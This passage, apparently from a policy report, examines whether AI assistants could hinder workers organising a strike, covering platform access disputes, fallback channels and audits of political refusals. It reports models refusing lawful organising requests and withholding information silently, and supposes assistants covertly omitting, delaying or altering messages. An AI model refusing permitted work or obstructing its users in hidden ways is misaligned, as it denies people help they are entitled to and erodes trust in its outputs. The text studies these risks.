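OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer their assistants in mainland China, so the global shares are a poor guide to what people there use. DeepSeek is the only Chinese service in the session count, which leaves out ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese companies have gone further in joining the steps together. In January 2026 Alibaba connected its Qwen app to its shopping site Taobao, its travel and map services, and the payment service Alipay. A user could ask for a meal or a flight, choose among the suggestions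 and pay without leaving the conversation. A month earlier, ByteDance had introduced a phone on which Doubao could operate other companies' apps by tapping the screen for the user. Staufer and colleagues likewise found that Chinese agents were more often designed to control phones and computers directly.

Paying inside a chat places the model, the app, the shop and the payment service with one company or its affiliates, though a person may still approve each purchase. A worker in Hangzhou who bought a train ticket to a meeting this way would rely on that group at every step. If the assistant offered only a later train, she could miss the meeting even though it had not refused any request.

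## Whether people can switch assistants or do without them

The worker in Hangzhou whose assistant offered her only a later train could find out about the earlier one by calling the station, which would take a few minutes. The assistant is therefore hardly a chokepoint for train times, although she would call only if she suspected it had left something out.

People can get around an assistant by using another company's, by running an agent of their own, or by going back to telephones, direct messages and meetings. Sometimes one person can do this alone, as when a technician who doubts what ChatGPT told her about labour law asks Claude. If the problem is with the assistant that sorts her colleague's inbox, he has to act, because changing her own assistant will not help. A group that wants common knowledge of a date has to switch together, because everyone must know that the others are using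 the new channel too.

### Replacing the assistant on a phone

People can already switch assistants easily for questions and drafts, and many use more than one chatbot. An assistant that acts for its user is harder to replace, because it needs access to other apps through the phone's operating system. On Android phones, Google gave much of that access almost exclusively to its own assistant, Gemini, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. About 60 per cent of mobile users in Europe have Android phones.

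On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants free access to 11 Android features. The order applies the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that sets duties for the largest digital platforms.

| Purpose | Features that Google must open |
|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | A long press on the home button; a spoken wake word that works even with the screen off |
| Understanding the situation | Data that apps store on the phone; context, such as location and screen contents, for unprompted suggestions; live input from the microphone, camera and screen |
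| Acting | Tasks inside other apps, such as sending a message; control of apps through their screens; phone settings |
| Computing | Google's models on the phone; a rival's own models on the phone; running in the background |

Google has to do this in Android 18, the next major version, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. A technician in Lyon should then be able to ask her preferred assistant to text her colleagues and put a meeting in her calendar.

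The order requires Google to make Gmail, Calendar, Messages and Phone available to rival assistants, but other developers choose which tasks their apps offer to assistants, and a messaging company could offer none. A rival assistant could still try to operate the app through its screen, as a person would, but the app might detect and block it.

An assistant needs the user's consent to use any of the features. For five of them (tasks inside apps, screen control, phone settings, stored app data and context), Google may also require a certificate that the assistant meets privacy and security standards. Google must start accepting applications for the certificate on 1 May 2027, and each assessment must finish within four weeks.

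Google objects that giving outside apps such deep access would bypass hardware-level protections that phone makers usually vet (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The company has an obvious commercial interest in this objection, but organisers have reason to take it seriously, because an assistant that reads stored messages and watches the screen could tell an employer which workers were wavering. The five restricted features do not include live microphone and camera input, so people depend mainly on the consent prompt and general privacy law for protection there.

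Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, points out that Google, or a body it approves, will decide which of its competitors are certified. The five restricted features are almost exactly those that a rival needs most. Some of the criteria, such as "advanced reasoning capabilities", are hard to test from outside, and Google may suspend a certified assistant using its own evidence of serious harm. In an earlier decision, the Commission refused to let Apple choose who could benefit.

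A union that built its own agent might therefore need Google's approval before the agent could send messages from members' phones. Even a prompt approval could take four weeks, which is too long if the strike is next week. The order mainly helps people who set up a second assistant well before they need it, and only on Android phones in the EU.

A companion decision may improve what the second assistant can find. It requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines from January 2027, and chatbots that offer search can qualify to receive it. Both decisions are binding but can be challenged in court, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

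### Websites that refuse agents

A website can still block an assistant that has full access to the phone. The leading American case concerns the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. When a user asks Comet to find something on Amazon, the agent takes screenshots of the browser window, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that it did not allow this. Perplexity chose not to attach the label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent.

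Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained, Mondaq reports. The order never took effect because an appeals court paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

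The same court lifted the order on 4 August. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The Act punishes "whoever" does so without authorisation, which means a person or a company, so the agent itself cannot break it. The judges concluded that Perplexity had not used the agent to get in, because only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers, while Perplexity receives screenshots and sends back instructions. In their view, the user accesses the site, using the agent as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

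That reasoning may not protect every tool organisers would want. The judges had to explain why an earlier case against Power Ventures was different. Power's site let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page, and one of its promotions caused messages to go to users' friends inside Facebook. The court held Power liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. An organising app that sent invitations through Facebook from its own servers would be more like Power's service than like Comet.

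Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But the August opinion had left Amazon free to regulate access through its contract with its customers, and on 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant. It told users that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to.

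*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for blocking Muse. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse could not see passwords. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, which also relied on contract law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August opinion had left open whether other facts about Perplexity's control over its agent would change the result.

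Perplexity has so far won protection from one kind of lawsuit, but that does not give its users a right to bring an agent onto a site. Shoppers lose little, because they can buy the item on Amazon themselves. A technician whose agent carries messages between several services would lose more, and she might also lose her account. Pattison and colleagues report that the head of product at the social network X threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access. A ban would cut her off from her contacts there as well as from her agent.

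Meta, whose agent is blocked from Amazon's shop, has itself excluded rival chatbots from WhatsApp, its messaging service. Pattison and colleagues list WhatsApp among the platforms whose terms restrict automated access. People can still message each other on WhatsApp without an assistant, so for now the exclusion limits their choice of assistant more than their ability to organise. It would matter more if most people came to read their messages through Meta's assistant.

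Chinese apps blocked ByteDance's phone agent, which operates apps by tapping the screen. Similar blocking could weaken the Android order, because even if Google gives a rival assistant the means to operate an app's screen, this will not help much if the app's owner refuses to serve the assistant.

### What happened to earlier tools that worked for users

Technical details as small as the label Perplexity left off have decided whom earlier tools served. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) traces this through ad blockers, recommender systems, automated investment advisers and spam filters.

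Ad blockers relied on EasyList, a list of ads to block that volunteers maintained and anyone could read, copy or change. By the late 2010s one of these blockers, Adblock Plus, had roughly 100 million users. In 2019 Google announced Manifest V3, a new standard for Chrome browser extensions. Extensions could previously inspect each request a page made and cancel it, but under Manifest V3 they give Chrome a set of rules in advance for it to apply. Chrome limits the number of rules.

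Google changed Chrome's extension standard in a way that limits what ad blockers can do, though it did not ban any of them. The company said the change would improve security and speed. This claim had some merit, since about 90 per cent of EasyList's rules for blocking page resources went unused in typical browsing. But Google also sells more of the ads that blockers target than any other company. Firefox kept the old standard, and the blocker uBlock Origin still works fully there.

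The history of spam filters is more worrying for organisers. From the 1990s, volunteers published lists of addresses that sent spam, and senders could see the criteria fairly easily and contest a listing. When spam became an industry, large email providers turned to filters trained on their own customers' data. Inboxes became much cleaner, but senders could no longer find out why a message had failed to arrive, and the main industry forum on spam filtering does not publish its proceedings. Small independent senders, such as a union that runs its own mailing list for ten thousand technicians, now face barriers they often cannot examine, so email is a less dependable fallback than it looks.

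Recommender systems never had an open period, because the platforms controlled the data and the ranking from the start. When YouTube began favouring watch time over clicks around 2011, users had no way to keep the old ranking. Extensions can reorder the videos on the page, but they have no access to the ones YouTube considered and left out. An agent trying to add a strike forum to a list of results has the same difficulty if the platform never supplies the forum.

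Regulators required automated investment advisers, known as robo-advisors, to ask clients about their finances and tolerance for risk. Audits later found that some questions had no effect on the client's risk category, and that firms could recommend very different portfolios for the same category. The firms met the requirement but still chose the defaults. A rule that an assistant must ask the user before sending a message could fail similarly if the assistant had already chosen the recipients and wording.

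Gamba and colleagues conclude that users can challenge such choices together only if they can see, without the platform's help, what the tool does, have infrastructure that the platform does not control, and have a formal way to contest decisions. Ad blocking still has independent infrastructure because of Firefox. Spam filtering lost all three even as it improved for the individual user.

The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI applications to outside tools, only partly meets the conditions. Anyone can propose changes to it, read the discussions and run the software. But the foundation that houses it leaves budgets, strategic investments and membership rules to a board of large companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. User groups have no formal standing, and nobody can appeal a change on the grounds that it harms users. The web's main standards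 body, by contrast, has design principles that rank users' interests above those of page authors. Most people also use agents that run on a provider's servers, and the provider decides which tools those agents may call.

Four American and European histories cannot show that AI agents will go the same way. Gamba and colleagues also do not settle whether spam filters had to become centralised to improve. The ad-blocking case can support a more hopeful reading, since one independent browser, Firefox, has been enough to keep an ad blocker fully working. But a user who moves to Firefox changes only what she sees. If a union's agent can reach members only when their agents accept its messages, the union gains little when a few members move to independent software.

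### A right to delegate

Some researchers want the law to settle these disputes by recognising a right to use an agent. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines this as an account holder's right to have an automated agent do, in her name, what she may already do herself. She could revoke the agent's authority at any time. The right would not let the agent scrape a site, defeat security checks or take over the account.

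They use an economic model to compare three arrangements. If the platform controls delegation, it can wait until others have invested and then demand a share. Suppose the technicians' union spends six months adapting an agent to one messaging service. The service can then threaten to block the agent unless the union pays, and a union that foresees this will invest less. If the user controls delegation, that threat weakens, but the agent's maker does not bear all the harm the agent may cause, so it will spend too little on precautions such as preventing leaks of other people's messages.

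Zhang and Xu therefore favour certified delegation. Under this approach, a platform could exclude agents that did not meet set standards for authorisation, security, data use and auditing, but could not refuse agents that met them merely for being automated. In their simulations, this wastes less value than either extreme. The simulations use assumed numbers to illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate the effect in any real dispute.

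The model supports organisers less strongly than it supports shoppers. Zhang and Xu find that the case for platform control is stronger where privacy in people's social connections or harm to third parties matters most. These conditions describe messaging services and contact lists fairly well. A technician can consent to an agent reading her messages, but they include what her colleagues wrote.

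Pattison and colleagues instead start from a strong presumption that anyone entitled to use a service may use it through an agent. Platforms would have to disclose what they block and why, and could restrict agents only as far as a concrete risk required. Fraud or server load could justify a restriction, but protecting a platform's own agent from competition could not. Agents would have to identify themselves. But where a person could visit a site anonymously, her agent could show that someone had authorised it without revealing who, which would matter a great deal to workers who fear dismissal.

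They also accept that some forums for people may exclude agents if there is a specific justification. A union might well want to exclude them from its forum because a manager's agent could collect names there.

Either proposal would make it quicker to replace one agent with another, unless the platform also did the certifying. The platform would then be in a position like Google's under the Android order. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act is about commerce, so it would do little for a technician whose messaging service refused her agent.

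### Running a model of one's own

The technicians could avoid depending on an assistant company by using an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters so that others can run it. Once they have a copy, nobody can withdraw it remotely. When US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, its customers had no copies they could keep running.

Such models should soon be easier to run on phones. Under the Android order, rival companies can install their own models on the same terms as Google's, with the same access to the phone's hardware. The Commission lists summarising, proofreading and speech recognition among the uses of models on phones, and says that they can work offline. A model with these abilities is enough to draft a strike notice, or to check whether another assistant's summary of a message has kept the date.

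It helps less with the other steps. A model without a connection cannot find a forum that opened last week. If it goes online, it needs a search service, and that service can leave the forum out. A bank or a messaging company can also refuse an agent, no matter which model it runs on.

A model run locally could still work against its user, since every copy would carry any tendency hidden in its training. But the developer could no longer see the conversations or change the model's behaviour in response to them. To obstruct a strike, the developer would have to build the obstruction in beforehand, without knowing which workers would plan one or when.

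Most technicians will not set up a model themselves. One could run it on a server for the rest, but then they would all depend on her. They could at least replace her with another colleague fairly quickly, since anyone could install the same model elsewhere.

### Telephones, texts and meetings

Older channels may be enough even for a large group. Suppose that one of the ten thousand technicians rings three colleagues, each of whom rings three more from an agreed list with no overlaps. If each person gets through to k others, the number who have heard after n rounds is

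1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ

With k = 3, the chain reaches 9,841 people after eight rounds and everyone in the ninth. At 15 minutes per round, nine rounds take two and a quarter hours. If half the calls fail, k falls to 1.5, and reaching everyone takes about 21 rounds, or a little over five hours. If more than two-thirds of the calls fail, each person reaches fewer than one other on average, and the chain dies out.

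An obstructor who controlled call screening on people's phones could produce that last result without blocking every call, but the technicians could respond by having each person ring six colleagues instead of three. A list of who works at each site is a harder requirement to meet. If the only record is in an assistant's memory, the technicians have to get it from the assistant before they can stop using it.

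The speed of a detour depends on what people are trying to do:

| Task | Quick way around | What could slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | A second assistant, a search engine or a colleague | The second assistant may use the same model |
| Sending a message | A text, a call or a conversation | The recipient's assistant may sort or screen it |
| Agreeing on a time | An announcement at a meeting, or a chain of calls | Nobody has an up-to-date contact list |
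| Collecting money | The bank's own app, or cash | The bank can hold a transfer, and cash does not travel quickly between forty sites |

A chain of calls also produces weaker common knowledge than a meeting. Each technician knows that the person who called her has heard the plan, but not how many others have. Simultaneous meetings at the forty sites would help if everyone knew that the other thirty-nine were taking place.

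The histories of earlier tools offer only indirect evidence about the loss of skill that Kulveit and colleagues expect. Gamba and colleagues cite research on robo-advisors in which first-time users were the least likely to change the default mix of investments. People who have only ever done a task through an automated tool may have no earlier habit to return to. But keeping a default doesn't show that someone is unable to choose, and some of those investors may have been content with it.

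The spam case is a closer parallel because it concerns a group's ability to act. Email administrators once argued over blocklists on mailing lists and at conferences. As filtering moved inside the large providers, the organised ability to challenge it collapsed, even though people still knew how to send email. Gamba and colleagues find that such an ability is hard to rebuild.

A union would probably weaken in the same way. Its contact list would go out of date, the person who kept it would retire, and new staff would not know whom to call, even though members could still use a telephone. These losses are easier to prevent than the loss of a personal skill, since a few people at each site can keep the list and rehearse the calls, but they are also easier to overlook while the assistants work well.

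### Knowing when to switch

When an AI service stops, its users find out at once. An outage leaves them without answers, Anthropic's withdrawal in June removed two named models, and Muse's users saw a message when Amazon blocked it. If many users then moved to a competitor, that would show how quickly people can switch when they know they need to, but not how they would react to an assistant that kept working while leaving the strike forum out of its answers.

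Counting new users of rival services would also miss people who waited for ChatGPT to come back. Someone who wants a recipe loses little by waiting a day, but a technician who waits a day to tell the night shift about Tuesday may be too late. The figures would show both as customers who stayed.

When obstruction is quiet, people have to notice it before they can switch. The share who escape it is roughly the share who notice, multiplied by the share of those who can then switch in time. If nine in ten could switch but only one in a hundred notices, fewer than one in a hundred escape on their own.

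A group can do better, because one person who notices a missing message can warn the rest. If each of the hundred data-centre workers independently has a 1 per cent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Among ten thousand technicians, who are harder to gather in one place, it is close to certain that someone will notice. These probabilities are too high if the assistants give everyone the same plausible account, because the workers will then tend to miss the problem together. Whoever notices still has to persuade the others that the message was not lost by accident.

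Disclosure would help with interference by platforms. Pattison and colleagues argue that a company that appears to offer full access while silently slowing users' agents may already be deceiving consumers under American law, and that the Federal Trade Commission could act on this. A technician who knew that her messaging service slowed outside agents could send the date herself. But a disclosure rule works only if the company knows about the interference and admits it, so it would do little about a misaligned model whose developer hasn't noticed anything wrong.

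People can also use a second channel all the time, not only when they suspect obstruction. If a union always sends strike dates by text as well as through members' assistants, members still get the dates when an assistant blocks them, even if nobody notices the obstruction. Sending both costs money and takes a little effort, and members get every message twice. If no message goes missing for five years, someone will probably suggest dropping the texts.

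## Whether assistants already refuse to help people organise

Open refusals are the easiest kind of obstruction to notice, and researchers can look for them by asking assistants for help and recording the answers. But researchers can't tell much from the number of refusals alone. An assistant that refuses one in five political requests might be avoiding politics in general, criticism of one government, or anything that helps people act together. The technicians at forty sites could put up with an assistant that wouldn't discuss elections more easily than one that wouldn't help them plan a strike. Political scientists drew this distinction when they studied China's human censors, years before anyone applied it to AI.

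### What China's human censors removed

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) compared two theories of Chinese censorship. One was that censors remove criticism of the state, and the other was that they remove posts that could lead to collective action, whether those posts attack or praise the state. Chinese websites do much of the censoring themselves, largely by hand, and usually delete an offending post within a day. King and colleagues copied posts from 1,382 sites in the first half of 2011 before the censors reached them, then checked repeatedly to see which had been removed.

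Online discussion comes in bursts. The researchers found 87 of them, identified the event behind each, and calculated

censorship magnitude = share of posts removed during the burst − share removed at other times

The average was 27 percentage points for events with the potential for collective action, such as protests or the arrest of the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, compared with −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. Censors also targeted pornography and criticism of themselves. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodine in salt protects against radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province. The rumour had nothing to do with the state, but censors removed much of the discussion.

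This method missed anything that a site had blocked before publication. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts therefore wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them through accounts on 100 Chinese sites, randomly assigning which accounts would post about which events. Writing about a collective-action event instead of another current topic raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or opposed the government made no clear difference.

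The experiment also showed that making this distinction took a lot of human labour. Automatic filters held back 40 per cent of the posts for review, but they matched keywords and were poor at picking out collective action, so human readers had to correct them. A language model can read for meaning, so it could make the same distinction with far less human labour.

Not everyone accepts that collective action is the censors' main concern. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a later study of Chinese media censorship, contrasts this explanation with the view that the Communist Party tends to ban news that threatens its legitimacy. But the experiment is strong evidence about social media in 2013, because it randomly assigned what each account posted.

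Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers, later described how censorship can also work through friction, meaning added cost or delay that deters most people from something without making it impossible. If an assistant refuses to draft a strike notice, a committed organiser will spend twenty minutes writing it herself, but a colleague who was only half persuaded may put it off. In a finely balanced group, one such delay can stall the strike.

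### The same request in three places

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of AI models so far in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They gave ten models the same 216 political requests, each from a self-described ordinary citizen. Half asked for help organising a lawful, peaceful action, such as a protest, boycott or one-day strike, in two cities at the same time. The other half asked for help writing an essay or opinion piece alone. Each request supported or opposed a government policy and came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, with only the names of the cities and the government changed.

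The table gives the share of requests that the models openly refused in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place | Organising | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

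Among the Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi), asking for help to organise raised the refusal rate by 27.1 percentage points, while opposing the government raised it by 15.0. Even when requests supported government policies, the models refused 53.7 per cent of those to organise peaceful action, compared with 23.6 per cent of those to write something. For requests opposing the government, the figures were 65.7 and 41.7 per cent. Kimi, for example, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but refused for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

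The four assistants differed widely around this average. Organising raised refusals by 49 percentage points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but DeepSeek refused requests to organise slightly less often than other requests. DeepSeek refused 90.3 per cent of all requests set in China, so its refusals there could not rise much further. Doubao refused 98.6 per cent of requests set in China, so nearly all of its 49-point difference must have come from requests set elsewhere. A technician in Lyon who asked Doubao to help organise a strike might therefore be refused about as often as one in Wuhan.

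Liu and colleagues also tried 12 non-political requests, such as organising a charity book drive. Organising raised the Chinese models' refusals by only 8 points on these requests, which suggests they were reacting mainly to politics. This comparison is much less certain than the others because it used so few requests and only four models.

The Chinese models were less selective than the human censors had been, refusing 42 per cent of requests to write criticism that did not call for any action. They did not refuse because they mistook criticism for organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, Doubao often declined, but the other three labelled 95 per cent of the writing tasks correctly.

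A government loses information when a model refuses that much. China's leaders can learn from complaints on social media which local officials are corrupt or incompetent, and King and colleagues think this is one reason the censors leave criticism up. A company that makes a model doesn't benefit from this information, and it may face a penalty if the model helps with the wrong request, so refusing too much is safer for the company, especially when the rules are vague.

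### Deflection and soft censorship

When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the effect of organising was almost the same, at 29.2 points. But the models deflected 23 per cent of the political requests, compared with 2 per cent in English, by sending the user to official channels or giving a heavily qualified answer. Counting only open refusals in Chinese therefore makes the models look more helpful than they are. By that count, setting a request in China instead of abroad raised refusals by 18 points. The difference was 32 points when heavily qualified answers were included.

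*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard censorship, where a model openly refuses, from soft censorship, where it leaves out or plays down information. The paper uses both terms without assuming that anyone intended the result, which is sensible, since an outsider usually cannot tell whether anyone did.

Researchers asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3 per cent of the answers were refusals. They counted an omission when a model left out a crime or achievement that at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned. Baidu's model, Wenxiaoyan, seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but often left out such details. The evidence for this is thin, because the models agreed on a crime for only nine of the Chinese-born figures. Most of the models were Western, so the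 80 per cent standard may count a different point of view as an omission. Shorter answers also leave out more, whatever the reason for their length.

The other audit could compare the model's reasoning with its answers, because DeepSeek's R1 shows its written reasoning before it answers. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored elsewhere. R1 openly refused 12 of them, or 1.9 per cent. On another 72 topics, or 11.1 per cent, the reasoning addressed the question but the answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Nothing like this happened with 20 harmless topics. The 72 cases mostly involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

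Some of those 72 answers were so plainly off the subject that a user would notice. Subtler omissions are more worrying for organisers, because the technicians would have no second answer to compare unless they asked for one. Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and found that R1's own answers used words such as "transparency", "participation" and "oversight" less often than V3's. This suggests what R1 left out but doesn't establish it, since V3 may simply have a different style.

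Neither audit tested requests for help with organising. They show that models can withhold political information without openly refusing, and that a low refusal rate is weak evidence that an assistant is helpful.

### American and European assistants

The US models that Liu and colleagues tested were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They refused none of 288 requests set in democracies. Half of the requests were for help organising, and some of these were set in American cities. This is the best available evidence that leading American assistants will help people plan an ordinary protest or strike in the United States.

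The four models were much less willing to help people organise in China. The published percentages imply that they refused 67 requests in total, including at least 64 of the 144 requests to organise there, or about 45 per cent. Roughly three-quarters of the refusals to help organise concerned action against a government policy. The models may have refused for users' safety, since organising a protest in China can lead to arrest, but the experiment did not test this. If one of the forty sites were in Shenzhen, the same assistant might help workers at the other thirty-nine join a strike but refuse to help those in Shenzhen.

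The two small open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, refused nearly half of the requests for help with organising. Technicians who run their own model to escape a company's rules may therefore still be refused, although larger open-weight models may behave differently.

Liu and colleagues did not test a European model. Noels and colleagues tested one, from the French company Mistral, and it refused more often than every other Western model they tested except Gemini with its default safety filters. But their questions were about politicians, and Mistral's model may have refused some of them only because it did not recognise the person. Little is known about how European assistants respond to someone planning a strike.

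Results for one model may not hold for its successor. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of requests based on Wikipedia articles, while GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent. A company could tighten its rules just as quickly, and the people most affected might be the first to notice.

### Why a refusal reaches further than a deleted post

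An assistant can intervene much earlier than a censor who deletes finished posts, by refusing to help someone draft a notice, translate it for colleagues who speak another language, or work out which shifts have to walk out together. Liu and colleagues point out that social media moderation never affected these ordinary tasks. A refusal also affects private work that the person may never have meant to publish.

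However, each refusal obstructs organising less than deleting a post would. Deletion keeps the message from everyone who had not yet read it, but a technician whose assistant will not write the notice can write it herself. A refusal to translate is harder to work around if nobody at her site speaks the other language.

Refusals are also much harder for outsiders to count than deleted posts. King and colleagues could return to a public web page and see that a post had gone. When an assistant refuses, usually only the user and the company have a record. Researchers therefore have to send their own requests, which may differ from what real organisers ask. For example, Liu and colleagues started a new conversation for every request, so their results do not show how an assistant treats someone whose earlier messages it remembers. The results also do not show whether an agent would send the notice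 after drafting it.

### Whose rules the models follow

The Chinese results fit the law Chinese companies work under. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes 2023 rules that forbid AI services to produce content undermining national unity or social stability. Services with the "capacity for social mobilization" must pass a security assessment before release. By November 2025, 611 AI services had completed the registration that China requires before a public launch, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

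Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between about 10 and 60 per cent of the questions, and the five American models refused at most 2.8 per cent. ChatGLM refused the least of the Chinese models and was the only one of them released before the rules took effect. This suggests that the rules mattered, but ChatGLM also came from a university setting, which might explain the difference.

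Neither study can prove that regulation caused the refusals. Liu and colleagues changed only the place names between versions of a request, so they can show that the setting affects a model's answer. But they could not assign models to countries at random, and Chinese and American developers use different training data and methods as well as working under different laws. Decades of censorship have also removed much writing about protest from the Chinese internet, so a model could learn some of the pattern of refusals without anyone adding a rule. American models are exposed to the same material. Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* research in which both GPT-4o and Claude Opus answered more favourably to the Chinese government when they were using Chinese than when they were using English.

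This evidence best supports people who fear the company or government behind the assistant. Widely used assistants already treat organising differently from expressing opinions, and a state that wants this distinction can require companies to enforce it. Kapoor and colleagues argued that a company could use refusal training to impose any rule, and the Chinese models may show what that looks like in practice.

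The evidence gives much weaker support to the view that a misaligned AI could prevent resistance. Models can recognise organising when someone asks for it outright. The three that agreed to classify the requests correctly identified almost every request to organise, though piecing together a secret plan from scattered messages would be harder. But nothing in the refusals suggests that the models were pursuing goals of their own, since an AI trying to avoid being shut down would have no obvious reason to obstruct a peaceful march for a pension reform.

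None of the 18 policies in the experiment concerned AI. A more direct test would be to ask an assistant to help organise a strike at the data centre that runs it, and then an otherwise identical strike at a bakery. If it refused to help only with the data-centre strike, that would be a reason to investigate, but the company might have written a rule requiring the refusal.

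## Whether an assistant could obstruct people without being noticed

An assistant could leave a colleague's message out of a worker's summary instead of openly refusing to help. Whether the omission stays hidden depends on who else can detect it. Workers can compare what they sent with what they received, outside auditors can send test messages through their own accounts, and the developer has records of what the assistant received and did.

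The table ranks five kinds of obstruction by how easily each of these observers could notice them, with 1 the easiest. The ranks are rough judgements based on how each method works, not measurements.

| Kind of obstruction | One user | Users who compare notes | Outside auditors | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delay | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Altered wording | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
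| Low ranking | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Omission from a summary | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

A worker on her own can spot a delay from the time on a message, but she has no reason to look for a message she never heard of. Comparing notes helps most with altered wording. If the sender wrote that he was stopping work on Tuesday and the recipient read that he had "concerns", they can see the difference by putting their phones side by side. Auditors who plant test messages can use a program to count how many summaries left them out. Deciding whether a paraphrase is fair takes more work, because every summary changes the wording. Delays are easy to find in the developer's records because the records include times.

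Almost everyone would find it hard to prove that an assistant ranked a message too low, because there is no agreed correct order. An assistant might put a message about a strike eighteenth because the worker receiving it rarely writes to the sender.

### What one user notices

People tend to follow an AI system's ranking even when it is badly skewed. The University of Washington (2025) reports a hiring experiment in which participants showed little bias when they chose without help, but followed an AI system's severely biased recommendations about 90 per cent of the time.

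An assistant can also influence the sender by suggesting what to write. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University tested this with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided, some received autocomplete suggestions that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the same arguments before they started. On a five-point scale, the people who received suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who wrote unaided. Reading the list had a weaker effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of people who saw suggestions but accepted none.

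Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were biased. Roughly three-quarters of those who had its help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the second experiment, which covered topics such as the death penalty and fracking, the researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in participants' views. A label warning workers that their assistant may be biased would therefore probably not protect them.

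The experiments measured opinions only shortly after the writing, and a half-point shift on a survey is much smaller than a decision not to strike. But in a finely balanced group, one slightly more hesitant worker can stall the strike.

### What users find by comparing notes

A messaging company has already blocked messages without telling the sender or the recipient. Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) reports tests of WeChat, the most popular chat app in China, which then had 806 million monthly users. In earlier tests by Citizen Lab, which is based at the University of Toronto, the sender of a blocked message saw a notice attributing the block to local laws and regulations. By June 2016, WeChat had stopped showing the notice. A message naming Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, did not arrive, and the two people could discover this only by comparing their chat logs.

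The researchers made the comparison themselves, using two accounts registered to phone numbers in mainland China, one to a Canadian number and one to an American number. They sent 26,821 keywords that other Chinese apps had blocked, at first pasting in a few hundred at a time. When a batch failed to arrive, they sent half of it, then half of whichever part failed, until they found the cause. Nine rounds of halving are enough to find one blocked word among 500.

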